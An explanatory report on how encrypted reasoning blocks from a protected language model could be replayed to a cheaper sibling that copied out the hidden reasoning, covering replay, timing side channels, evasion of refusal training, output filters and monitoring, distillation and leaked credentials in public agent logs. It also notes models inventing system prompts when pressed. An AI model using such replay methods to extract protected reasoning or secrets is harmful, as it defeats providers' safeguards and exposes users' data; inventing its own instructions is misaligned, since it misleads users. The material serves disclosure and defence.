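# Cross-model access-control failures: when a less protected model can read what a protected model writes

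## How models come to share data, and what an access check decides

Access control determines who may read or change what in a computer system. A cross-model access-control failure can happen when one company runs several AI models. The company has protected one model against revealing some piece of information, but a user gets it through another model that can read the same data. The protected model may have worked exactly as its makers intended, because the fault lies in the two models' shared access to the data.

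In the best-documented example, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) got cheaper models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to copy out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones. The way these companies sell their models helps explain why anyone would build a system that allows this, as does some security theory that long predates language models.

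### Model families and their safeguards

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sells models of different prices and strengths, and so do its competitors. A customer's program reaches all of a provider's models through the same API (application programming interface, which lets one piece of software send requests to another) and picks a model by naming it in the request. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, describes how nineteen Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much stronger Fable 5.2, respond to the same setting. Siblings are models that a customer can reach from one provider through one interface.

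Siblings often differ in their safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from giving out what it should not, such as training to refuse certain requests or a filter on the output. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* refers to "less capable models with weaker safeguards". The *Thinking* page documents one difference. Six of the nineteen models may refuse when a user asks them to write out their hidden reasoning as part of the answer. The six include no Haiku models, but they also include no Mythos models, which are among Anthropic's strongest, so strength alone doesn't determine which models are on the list. The list also covers only one kind of refusal.

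Providers protect some models less than others for mostly mundane reasons. Panfilov and colleagues point out that providers tune the smaller models in a family for low cost and speed, and filtering every answer makes a model more expensive and slower to run. Engineers build new defences into new models, while older models without those defences stay on sale because customers have built software around them. A weak model also seems to need less protection, since it has less harmful knowledge to reveal and a competitor would gain little by copying it.

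That last judgement is sensible for each model considered alone, but it assumes that a model can only give out what it produced itself. In this report, the *protected model* is the one with strong safeguards, usually the provider's most capable, and the *less protected model* is a smaller, cheaper or older one with fewer safeguards. If the less protected model can read what the protected model wrote, only the less protected model's safeguards stand between the user and that text.

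### The stateless interface

Data can pass between models largely because the provider often does not store the conversation. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the text it processes each time must contain everything it should take into account, and someone has to store that text between requests. In a *stateless* interface, the client (the customer's program) stores it and resends the entire conversation with each new message: the standing instructions, the list of tools the model may use, and every earlier question and answer.

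Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in Paris. The model returns a request for a forecast, which completes the server's job. The client fetches the forecast, adds it to the transcript, and sends the whole transcript back. The server receives a long message that contains the work so far, and the model continues from there.

The client can read all of this transcript except the *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Providers now mostly hide these traces, partly to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The reasoning would be especially useful to a rival doing this. A trace can also contain sensitive or harmful material that the finished answer leaves out. But the model in the weather example needs its trace back to continue its reasoning partway through the task. The provider therefore encrypts the trace and sends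 it to the client as a *reasoning block*, which the client cannot read and has to return unchanged. On Anthropic's API, the server then decrypts the block and gives the original reasoning back to the model.

Some providers offer to store the trace themselves. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, after a tool call developers can either cite the earlier response by its identifier or send the reasoning back themselves. But storing every conversation for every customer costs money and complicates the service, as Panfilov and colleagues note, and some customers do not want the provider to store anything. For customers with "zero data retention", OpenAI treats the storage setting as off even if a request sets it to on, so the client has to keep the trace.

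### Why providers want blocks to travel

Letting only the model that wrote a block read it would be safer but less useful, because a task can move between models. A developer might start a hard task on an expensive model and switch to a cheap one for the routine remainder. The switch can also happen without the developer choosing it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Preserved thinking* (separate from the help article of the same title), a router may pick a different model for the next request, or a fallback may pass the request to another model after a refusal. If the new model cannot read the old one's block, it has to answer without that reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can make the next response slower and longer, and longer responses cost customers more.

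Long sessions create a similar demand. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. If a block were valid only after the exact messages that preceded it, compaction would make it invalid.

Panfilov and colleagues infer that conveniences of this sort lie behind *cross-model compatibility*, the property that one model accepts and reads a block written by another. They observe that providers could have restricted each block to its own conversation and model, but most chose a simpler arrangement with broader access. They had to infer the reason because, as of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed account of the cryptography it used. Anthropic has since narrowed which models' blocks each of its models can read.

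### What the encryption guarantees

From the outside, the blocks look like a standard construction known as authenticated encryption with associated data. Plain encryption keeps a message secret but does not necessarily reveal whether someone has meddled with the scrambled text along the way. Authenticated encryption adds a *tag*, a short string that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. In outline:

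(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

P is the readable text, K is the secret key, and N is a number used only once. Encryption produces the scrambled text C and the tag T. The associated data, A, is sent unencrypted but is used in calculating the tag. When the block comes back, the server reverses the process and gets either P or an error. If even one character of C or A has changed, the tag no longer matches, and nobody without K can feasibly make a new one that does. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the header of a reasoning block can include the model's name, the block type, a version and a key identifier.

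So a client cannot forge or alter a block, but it can still send a real one to the wrong place. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, tried both on Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces. Tampering with the encrypted data always produced an error, but the interfaces accepted an unaltered old block, even in a different session and even from a different account. Sending a valid, unaltered block somewhere it was not issued for is called a *replay*. Green noted that acceptance alone does not prove that a model took in the contents, so he looked for signs that it had. In one trial, a model reasoned about a social security number. When Green replayed the block to a new session on another account, the model produced the same number unprompted.

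The cryptography worked in that trial. The tag correctly showed that the provider's own system had made the block and that nobody had changed it since. Adding a model name to the header would not have helped by itself. The tag would guarantee that the name was the original one, but the provider would still have to write a rule comparing it with the model about to read the block, or bind the block to an account or conversation so that it fails elsewhere.

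### Authentication and authorisation

Security engineers distinguish authentication, the check that Green's block passed, from authorization, the check that was never applied to it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines "authenticate" as verifying the identity of a person or other outside agent who makes a request, and "authorize" as granting someone access to certain information. For the blocks, authentication needs a wider sense that includes checking whether data is genuine. Authorization means checking whether a particular use of that data is allowed. Data can pass the first check and fail the second, just as a ticket to last night's concert is genuine but not valid for entry tonight.

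AWS's *Thinking encryption*, part of its documentation for Claude, states that the encrypted field is used to verify that the blocks "were generated by Claude". Verifying a block's origin does not determine which Claude model is authorised to read it, or for which customer.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles bear directly on shared data. One is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They also caution designers about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. A server comes close to doing this when it opens a block only because it issued that block earlier.

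The other is least common mechanism, which tells designers to minimise the mechanisms that more than one user shares and all users depend on. They reason that every shared mechanism is a potential path for information to pass between users. Green's results led him to think that the providers were probably using a single global key for everyone's reasoning, which would be a clear example of a common mechanism.

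A vendor could not follow this second piece of advice strictly and still sell a model family, because separate keys and formats for every model would end the easy switching that customers want. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings; they treat a violation as a symptom that needs careful review but may turn out to be harmless. On that reading, a shared block format is tolerable if something checks each use of it.

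### The confused deputy

The classic illustration of what happens when nothing does is a story in *The Confused Deputy*, which the programmer Norm Hardy published in 1988. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Users could give it the name of a file in which to put debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff had given it a licence to write to any file there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. One day a user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the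 file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say what the compiler should have done differently, because each obvious fix Hardy considers has a problem. Rejecting files in other directories would rule out a useful feature, and rejecting everything in SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody else later added the licence.

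Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and could not state which it was using for a given file. A program is a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks the authority for an action leads the program to use its own. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would not have a capability for them.

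A less protected model that reads a protected model's blocks is in much the same position as the compiler. The user cannot decrypt the block, but the provider's server decrypts it for the model, which then acts on the user's request. The model becomes a hazard when the provider lets it read the protected model's blocks, even if it hasn't changed since its release, just as the compiler became one when it was given its licence. The compiler wrote wherever it was told, whereas a model may refuse. But its refusal, unlike a permission check, depends on how the user words the request.

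### The same gap in ordinary web services

Hardy's problem involved a file name. On the web the equivalent is usually a number or a name in a request, and the mistake is common enough to have a standard label, *broken object-level authorisation*. It has first place in the list of API security risks from OWASP (2023), a non-profit organisation for software security, which advises developers to consider a permission check in every function that fetches data by an identifier from the user. An example takes two lines:

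- A customer logs in and asks for invoice 1041, which is hers, and the server sends it.
- She changes the number to 1042, which belongs to a stranger, and the server sends that one as well.

Her login is valid and she is allowed to use the invoice page, but the server never checks whether she may see the invoice she requested. *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, links the problem to servers that often do not fully track the client's state and rely on identifiers the client sends to decide which objects to open. Model interfaces share this pattern. A reasoning block is harder to abuse than an invoice number because nobody can guess a valid one, so a client has to obtain a real block first. Once it has one, the server must still decide whether this client, in this place, should get the contents.

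To understand a failure of this kind, it helps to ask what is shared, who else can read it, and which check is missing. At Tymshare, the compiler and its users shared a directory, and the harm came from writing to it, which anyone who could run the compiler could do. Nothing checked whose authority the compiler was using when it opened the output file. In Green's trial, two accounts shared a format and apparently a key, so anyone with an account and a copy of the block could have a model read it. The server checked that the block was genuine but not whose it was.

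## Hidden reasoning of a protected model read out by a cheaper sibling

Green came across the encrypted blocks by accident in May 2026, when he was connecting an AI agent to Claude and the interface returned an error about a signature in a "thinking" block. He wanted to know why anyone would sign a model's thoughts. After about twenty hours of experiments, most of them with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, he could move blocks between sessions and accounts but could not reliably extract their text. That summer, Panfilov and colleagues found a reliable way to extract it by giving the blocks to cheaper models.

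### What Green could and could not do

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green reports that he could also replay blocks from one OpenAI model to another. He writes that the Claude models "got fussy about this" but gives no further detail.

Green guessed that each provider uses a single global key because blocks could be replayed between accounts. If every account had its own key, a block from one account would have failed the tag check when another account sent it. The blocks passed, so the accounts probably share a key, and the simplest such arrangement is one key for everyone. A provider could also use several keys and write in each block's header which one to try, but the choice of key still wouldn't depend on which account sent the block. Green thought a single global key might matter to customers with zero data retention, since one rarely changed key would protect everyone's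 reasoning.

Replayed blocks usually had no visible effect on the conversation. Clear signs that a model had read one, like the social security number that turned up on a second account, were rare. But a trial with no visible effect is only weak evidence that the model ignored the block, because a model may read a block and have no reason to mention its contents.

Extracting a chosen secret was much harder. Green had a model think about something sensitive in one session, then tried to persuade a model in another session to print it from the replayed block. He found some evidence that the blocks contained the sensitive material. But if he had also told the model to keep the material from the user, it mostly obeyed, even after he moved the block to a new session. He remained convinced that some wording would work, though he admitted he couldn't prove it.

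Green had more success with a side channel, a way of learning a secret from something measurable about a system rather than from its output. His attack needs no replay. If a model reasons for longer when a hidden bit is 1 than when it is 0, both the length of the encrypted block and the time the model takes to reply reveal the bit. Green tested this on an eight-bit secret, with ten trials for each bit. Better encryption would not help, because the leak comes from how much the model reasons.

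Green then tried to extract the companies' own system prompts, the standing instructions a provider gives its model. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both refused to help, even after he had gone through an identity check, so he switched to Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which complied. He concluded that GPT and Claude models have no system prompt when a customer calls them through the API. Both still answered that they had one, and invented plausible text when he pressed them. Such inventions make it hard to use a model to recover hidden text, a problem Panfilov and colleagues later had to deal with too.

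Green reported the replays and the side channel to both companies through their bug bounty programmes. OpenAI told him that it could not reproduce his results, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in side channels or replays, though it might change its documentation to warn developers. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this view to "the providers", but in Green's account only Anthropic expressed it. Green called Anthropic's decision a fine one, but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's answer was defensible on the evidence he had sent, because he had shown that hidden text could travel but had mostly failed to extract it, despite trying hard.

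### An ordinary customer as the attacker

Panfilov and colleagues assume an attacker who has a normal API account but cannot see inside the provider's servers and does not have the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The attacker gets blocks by querying the protected model or by collecting blocks that other users have published. The only other requirement is a *decoder*, a model from the same provider that can read the blocks and will copy them out.

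What an attacker can do with a block depends on how freely it travels, and Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three grades of compatibility:

- **Session.** A user can send blocks back in a different order or in a later conversation. This lets an attacker make up a history that never happened.
- **User.** One user can send in blocks from another user's sessions. This exposes private information in other people's reasoning.
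- **Model.** One model can read blocks that another model wrote. This is what makes large-scale extraction practical.

Someone who wants to copy a protected model's reasoning for training does not need a block from one account to work in another. The same customer asks the original question and later submits the block, so a server that checked only whether the accounts matched would accept it. Green's trials between accounts were the most alarming for privacy, but the boundary between models mattered more for this attack.

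Panfilov and colleagues tested six models from each of three families in July 2026. They counted a pair as compatible only if the second model responded to the block's contents; the server accepting the block was not enough.

| Family | Models tested | Which blocks they could read | Decoder used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every model could read every other model's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's | Haiku 4.5 |
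| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | The GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from all six; the older models could not read GPT-5.6 blocks | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | Every model could read every other model's blocks | Robotics 1.6 |

For each provider, they looked for the weakest model that could read out the hidden reasoning. Google's was a robotics model, which could read blocks from the older Gemini 2.5 series as well as the newer ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not respond to the 2.5 blocks. In July 2026 the robotics model could read the reasoning of Google's flagship, a risk a company would not naturally consider when deciding how much protection its robotics model needs.

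In OpenAI's family, an attacker could not use an old model with old defences to read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had to use Luna, a small model from the current generation. Luna was harder to use as a decoder than Haiku 4.5 because it needed different handling for different blocks, whereas one fixed request worked on Haiku throughout the main test. The restriction made extraction more laborious but did not prevent it.

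Fable 5 is the exception in the Claude family. It could read the other models' blocks, but none of them could read its blocks, so an attacker could not use a cheaper Claude model to read a Fable 5 block. Outsiders can't tell how Anthropic arranged this. The server might have rejected the block, or accepted it without showing the text to the model. But a provider could evidently prevent other models from reading one model's reasoning while the rest of the family went on sharing theirs.

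The table is hard to reconcile with Green's difficulty, two months earlier, in getting Claude models to read each other's blocks. Anthropic may have changed something between May and July, or Green may have tried different models. His models might also have been able to read each other's blocks under conditions he didn't find. Panfilov and colleagues found that the way to get a replayed block read varied with the provider and the exact model. Green's remark is too short to show which explanation is right.

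### Why the protected model had nothing to refuse

Suppose someone asks Claude Opus 4.8 directly for its hidden reasoning. Anthropic has trained Opus to decline such requests. A filter on incoming messages may catch the request before it reaches Opus, and if Opus does comply, a filter on the output can look for text that matches the trace. Panfilov and colleagues say a direct attack is possible in some settings, but the attacker has to get past all these defences.

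In a replay, the attacker asks Opus only an ordinary question, such as a programming problem. Opus reasons, answers, and returns an encrypted block with its answer, as it does for every customer. Opus has no reason to refuse, and the answer contains nothing for a filter to catch. The attacker then sends the block to Haiku 4.5 with a request to copy out the reasoning. Opus is trained to refuse that request but never receives it, so more refusal training for Opus would have made no difference.

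Haiku then acts as a *decryption oracle*, a system that reveals the content of encrypted data to someone without the key.

Monitoring requests to the protected model does not help either, because the provider would see a customer asking programming questions. Panfilov and colleagues add that an attacker who starts from published blocks need not contact the protected model at all, since another user has already paid for the reasoning. All the evidence of extraction would be in the traffic to the cheaper model, which the researchers expect to be monitored less.

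The cheaper sibling made extraction easy enough to do thousands of times, but a protected model can also reveal its own reasoning when asked. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation. The attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best. They argue that some risk of this kind is unavoidable, because a model that continues from earlier reasoning must have it in readable form, and a user who can manipulate the model may be able to extract it.

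### How closely the copies match the originals

Since GPT and Claude models had invented system prompts for Green, a cheap model's transcript of hidden reasoning might also be invented. Only the providers have the originals, so Panfilov and colleagues compared the lengths of the two texts instead of their contents.

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. The API therefore reports how many tokens of hidden reasoning a model produced, even though the customer cannot read them. The researchers gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and noted the reported count for each answer. They had the decoder copy out the reasoning and then sent the copy to the original model as ordinary input, to see how many tokens that model counted in it. Using the original model for both counts avoids a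 mismatch, because different models can divide the same text differently. The measure is a simple ratio:

fidelity ratio = tokens in the recovered text ÷ tokens of reasoning reported by the API

A summary or a copy that broke off early would give a ratio well below 1, while a decoder that added extra text would give a ratio above 1. For most of the problems, the two counts were close across all the models tested. Because customers' bills depend on the reported counts, the researchers make the reasonable assumption that those counts are exact.

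A matching length is good evidence that the decoder was following a real text. If Haiku had been making up the reasoning, it would have had to guess the length of Opus's reasoning on each problem. But a decoder could still paraphrase or get a digit wrong without changing the length ratio much. The researchers describe the cheaper models as "fuzzy" decoders and say that they cannot verify every token.

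Some other evidence suggests that the contents are genuine. The recovered text is more detailed than the summaries providers offer instead, and in published logs it contained credentials that did not appear in the visible conversation. In one example, GPT-5's decoded reasoning consists of clipped, half-grammatical notes, with oddities like those Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025. The style of these notes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decoder, Luna, is also a GPT model and may write notes in the same style.

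How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a password needs every character to be right, but one who wants training data could use a loose paraphrase with the right steps in roughly the right order.

The test cannot be repeated in the same form. Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to the providers before publishing, and by August 2026 the providers' changes had stopped the attack from working.

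### The price of ten thousand traces

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720 at standard rates. They assume 12,000 tokens going into the model and 12,000 coming out for each trace, so the calculation is:

10,000 traces × 12,000 tokens = 120 million tokens in, and 120 million tokens out

$720 ÷ 120 = $6 for each million tokens in plus each million tokens out

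$720 ÷ 10,000 = 7.2 cents per trace

The cost rises in proportion to the length of the traces. The estimate leaves out what the attacker pays for the protected model to do the reasoning, which will often be the larger expense because stronger models cost more per token. Someone who collects published blocks avoids that expense. The estimate also assumes that the attacker extracts each trace on the first attempt, which is more realistic for Haiku than for Luna. For comparison, the researchers spent about $30,000 on API credits for their entire study.

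Even if the true cost of decoding were several times higher, a company that trains language models could easily afford it, so the price was no barrier.

### What the reasoning is worth to a competitor

Rival companies were trying to get this material before anyone had published a way to decode the blocks. In its February statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic objected to competitors doing it without permission. According to the statement, one of the three, DeepSeek, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, tried at a later stage to extract and reconstruct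 Claude's reasoning traces.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an organised attempt to extract protected reasoning, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. The operators manipulated interactions with the models rather than breaking the encryption or getting into a database. This description is consistent with a replay, but also with other methods.

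Reasoning is useful for distillation, which trains a student model to predict each token of a teacher model's text from the tokens before it. A final answer alone gives the student only a few tokens to imitate and doesn't show how the teacher reached them. A 12,000-token reasoning trace gives it 12,000 predictions to learn from and includes how the teacher broke up the problem and what it concluded at each stage.

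Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov measured the benefit in *How to steal reasoning without reasoning traces* (2026), which Panfilov and colleagues summarise. They put 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini and kept its visible answers and the summaries of its reasoning. They did not have the real traces, so they trained a separate model to write plausible long-form reasoning from the answers and summaries. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the result. It scored 76.0% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone.

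That is a gain of 7.6 percentage points from reconstructed reasoning. It suggests that the inexactness of decoded copies would not matter much for distillation. It also suggests that the replay flaw is slightly less important, because a competitor could get part of the benefit from text that providers share openly. The Qwen result does not show how much more the real traces would add.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, includes a section on protecting exact reasoning traces for the sake of cybersecurity. According to O'Shei, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those given the exact reasoning did better than those given high-level summaries, after the same kinds of further training. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it sells the answers and withholds the reasoning, but the result agrees with what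 Zhang and colleagues found and with the way distillation works.

Panfilov and colleagues also used their decoded traces to look for signs that distillation had already happened. They took 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the first 1% of Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning as the start of its own, and let it continue freely to an answer. They then measured how many short word sequences Kimi's answer shared with the opening of Opus's answer to the same problem. With this prefix, the overlap increased on 29 of the 30 problems, and the average overlap score rose from 0.160 to 0.305 on science and mathematics and from 0.203 to 0.289 on other subjects.

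To check whether any model would change its style after such a nudge, the researchers repeated the test with another open model, Inkling, and its overlap with Opus barely changed. They also had Kimi and Inkling start from each other's reasoning, and found no significant effect in either direction. So Kimi seems to respond to Opus's reasoning in particular. But the scores come from the closest match in batches of up to 100 answers, so they show that some answers became Opus-like but not what a typical answer looked like. The researchers call the findings suggestive but inconclusive and say that they cannot establish distillation. If Kimi did learn from Claude's reasoning, it may have done so without replayed blocks, since Anthropic had accused Moonshot of trying to obtain Claude's traces months before the researchers showed how to decode them.

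Providers cite safety, as well as commercial loss, as a reason to keep their models' reasoning from rivals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that companies have used distillation to build models close to the frontier and then released them without comparable safeguards. On this view, a leaked trace does harm beyond the commercial loss because it passes on the protected model's abilities without its refusals.

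Honest customers can also use the decoded reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found many cases where it did not match the summary that customers see. In one, the summary of Opus 4.8's work on a competition geometry problem shows the model deriving lengths and angles, but the decoded trace begins with the model recognising the problem and stating the answer before calculating anything. If Haiku's copy is accurate, a customer reading the summary would be mistaken about how the model reached its answer. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning on similar grounds, arguing that users pay for these tokens and that the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that many more people could check it.

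### Harmful detail that the answer leaves out

Providers train their models to keep harmful information out of their answers, but they are wary of training the reasoning in the same way. A model penalised for its reasoning may learn to make that reasoning look innocent, and the provider then loses a useful way to detect misbehaviour. So the model has some freedom to reason about dangerous subjects as long as its answer is safe. This compromise seems sensible as long as nobody outside the provider can read the reasoning.

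Panfilov and colleagues tested what happens when somebody can read the hidden reasoning. They adapted a question about car theft from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to encourage Opus 4.8 to think at length and then give a harmless answer. The visible answer advised manufacturers on making cars harder to steal. Haiku 4.5's copy of the reasoning included the weaknesses that thieves exploit and the makes of car that had them. A filter on Opus's output would have correctly passed the answer, because it was harmless.

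This was a single demonstration on a fairly mild subject, so it does not show how often Opus would work through something much more dangerous before giving a safe reply. It is consistent with earlier research by Zhou and colleagues, who found in 2025 that open reasoning models, whose traces anyone can read, could also put harmful material in their reasoning.

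## Secrets and planted instructions in published agent logs

Customers who decode the reasoning behind their own questions take information from the provider. If they decode a block from somebody else's session, they may also take that person's information. This works only if that person left the block where strangers can download it and the provider accepts blocks it issued to another account, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the first half of 2026.

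### How the blocks become public

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and reading files. Researchers publish logs of these sessions so that others can check their results. PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train language models by themselves, has published raw sessions for this reason. Long sessions are also expensive to repeat, so other people may download one and continue where it stopped. Some logs probably become public by accident, when a developer uploads a project folder without noticing that it contains the agent's log.

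Encrypted blocks end up in an agent's log because the client stores the conversation, and the log is more or less that stored conversation. The blocks appear between the readable messages and accumulate unnoticed. *AIの思考ログは、暗号化されているから安全ではなかった*, a post by jqit_suwa on a Japanese site for programmers, describes a count of the blocks in one developer's own Claude Code logs, which found 5,419 blocks containing 19.6 MB of unreadable text.

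Before sharing a log, a careful publisher replaces names, passwords and keys with placeholders, by hand or with a program. Neither method works on an encrypted block. The publisher can't see whether the block contains a password, and changing one character makes the whole block invalid, so the publisher can only keep it or delete it.

### Why reasoning repeats private data

*Leaky Thoughts* (Tommaso Green et al., 2025) found that models mostly don't keep private data out of their reasoning, even when told to. Each prompt gave the model a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and a profile of an invented person with 26 details, such as age and health conditions. It then asked whether the model should share one of those details. Combining 20 profiles, 8 kinds of task and 26 details made 4,160 prompts.

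The prompts told the models to write placeholders instead of private values in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in roughly 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used one in about 5%. Private values appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, and in close to half for six of the models.

Green and colleagues then read 100 of the leaking traces. In 74.8% of the leaks, the model had simply recalled a value, for example writing down the user's age when asked about it. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, privacy in the answers improved by 9.85 percentage points on average, but private data appeared in the reasoning 12.35 points more often, which is a problem for anyone who publishes logs.

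As a remedy, the researchers replaced the private values in the reasoning before the models wrote their answers. This made the models less useful, and the proportion of task-required details they shared fell by 8.13 percentage points.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends the finding to confidential records about third parties. In the four model families tested with reasoning switched on, 3% to 49% of complete replies leaked protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. For Qwen3 8B, reasoning reduced leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

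All of this evidence comes from open models, whose traces anyone can read, and much of it comes from artificial tests. Until the summer of 2026, outsiders had no comparable way to read the hidden reasoning of Claude or GPT models in real use.

### What a scan of public logs found

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face that still contained reasoning blocks. Using the cheaper models as decoders, they recovered 315,320 traces, 237,209 from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models. They say the collection also included Gemini sessions, but the GPT and Claude traces already add up to the total.

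They found at least one leak in 1,028 blocks (0.3%), spread over 328 sessions (4.9%). The session percentage is more useful for deciding whether to publish a log, because people share whole sessions and a single block with a leak is enough to expose a password.

The researchers give several easily confused totals for the leaked items. The table below groups their detailed counts. Each value counts once, however many times it appeared.

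| Kind of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Of these, found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The paper's headline figures, 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, include benchmark sessions, where much of the personal data is invented. ClawBench, for example, tests agents on everyday online tasks and gives them a fictional customer with a passport and payment card. Adding the 363 technical identifiers brings the total for the three main categories to 912. The figure of 704 excludes benchmark sessions but includes the "other" items that 912 omits, so the 704 items are not a subset of the 912.

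The leak was less serious than even the total of 704 suggests, because 279 of the items are file or repository paths. A path may reveal a username or project name, but it rarely gives anyone access. The 126 credentials are more serious: 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. Someone with a working API key can run up charges on its owner's account or use any service the key gives access to.

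The personal information from genuine sessions was mostly names (130), postal addresses (36) and email addresses (30). Some of it probably belonged to people who were not involved in the session. In one decoded trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through a list of named people with the hairdressing services, prices and commissions next to each name.

### Secrets that only the reasoning contained

Of the 704 items, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the same log, where an attacker could have found them with an ordinary text search. Only decoding exposed the other 64, which included 11 API keys, 3 access tokens and 2 passwords.

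Panfilov and colleagues suggest two ways an item could appear only in the reasoning. The user may have removed it from the visible text before publishing, or the model may have brought it in from memory without the user typing it. A decoding error could also make a key seem to appear only in the reasoning, because if the cheaper model copied one character wrongly, the key would match nothing in the visible log. But the 640 matches suggest that the decoders usually copied such strings correctly, which the earlier comparison of text lengths could not show.

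The researchers point out that even if every user had removed every secret from the visible text, the 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks. They therefore do not think the small share, 9%, is the main concern. Their point seems right, and it means the flaw did the most harm to careful publishers, since careless ones had already exposed their keys in the visible text.

Users about to publish a session sometimes ask the agent to anonymise it or clean it up, which could itself put secrets into the reasoning. The agent works out what to remove in its hidden reasoning, where it rereads the conversation and writes out the sensitive values. In one decoded trace, GPT-5.2 Codex listed the API keys that had to be removed from a repository before it went on GitHub. After such a request, the visible files may end up clean, but the log gains a new encrypted block listing everything the user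 wanted to hide.

In another case, a user had pasted an API key into the chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the key in its reasoning, noted that it should not repeat the key in its reply, and decided to warn the user. This was a good way to handle the reply, but publishing the reasoning block would still have exposed the key.

### How far to trust the counts

Language models labelled the traces in two passes. In the first, Haiku 4.5 looked for anything sensitive and flagged 27,165 traces, or 8.6%. The researchers meant this pass to be over-inclusive, and many of the hits were placeholders, variable names, or test data. A stricter classifier then judged 6,950 of the flagged traces and found a real leak in 1,028. The other 20,000 or so did not get a second check, so the 0.3% figure could be too low.

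However, some instructions required the classifier to count doubtful items as real and to accept a whole group of values if one of them was real. This may explain why the final count includes many file paths, even though the same instructions listed file paths among the things to reject.

The classifier also judged each secret only by its form, so a string that looked like a random, well-formed key counted as real even if the conversation mentioned that the owner had cancelled it. Panfilov and colleagues call some of the credentials live, but they deleted the secrets after counting them, and the scan doesn't show how many still worked.

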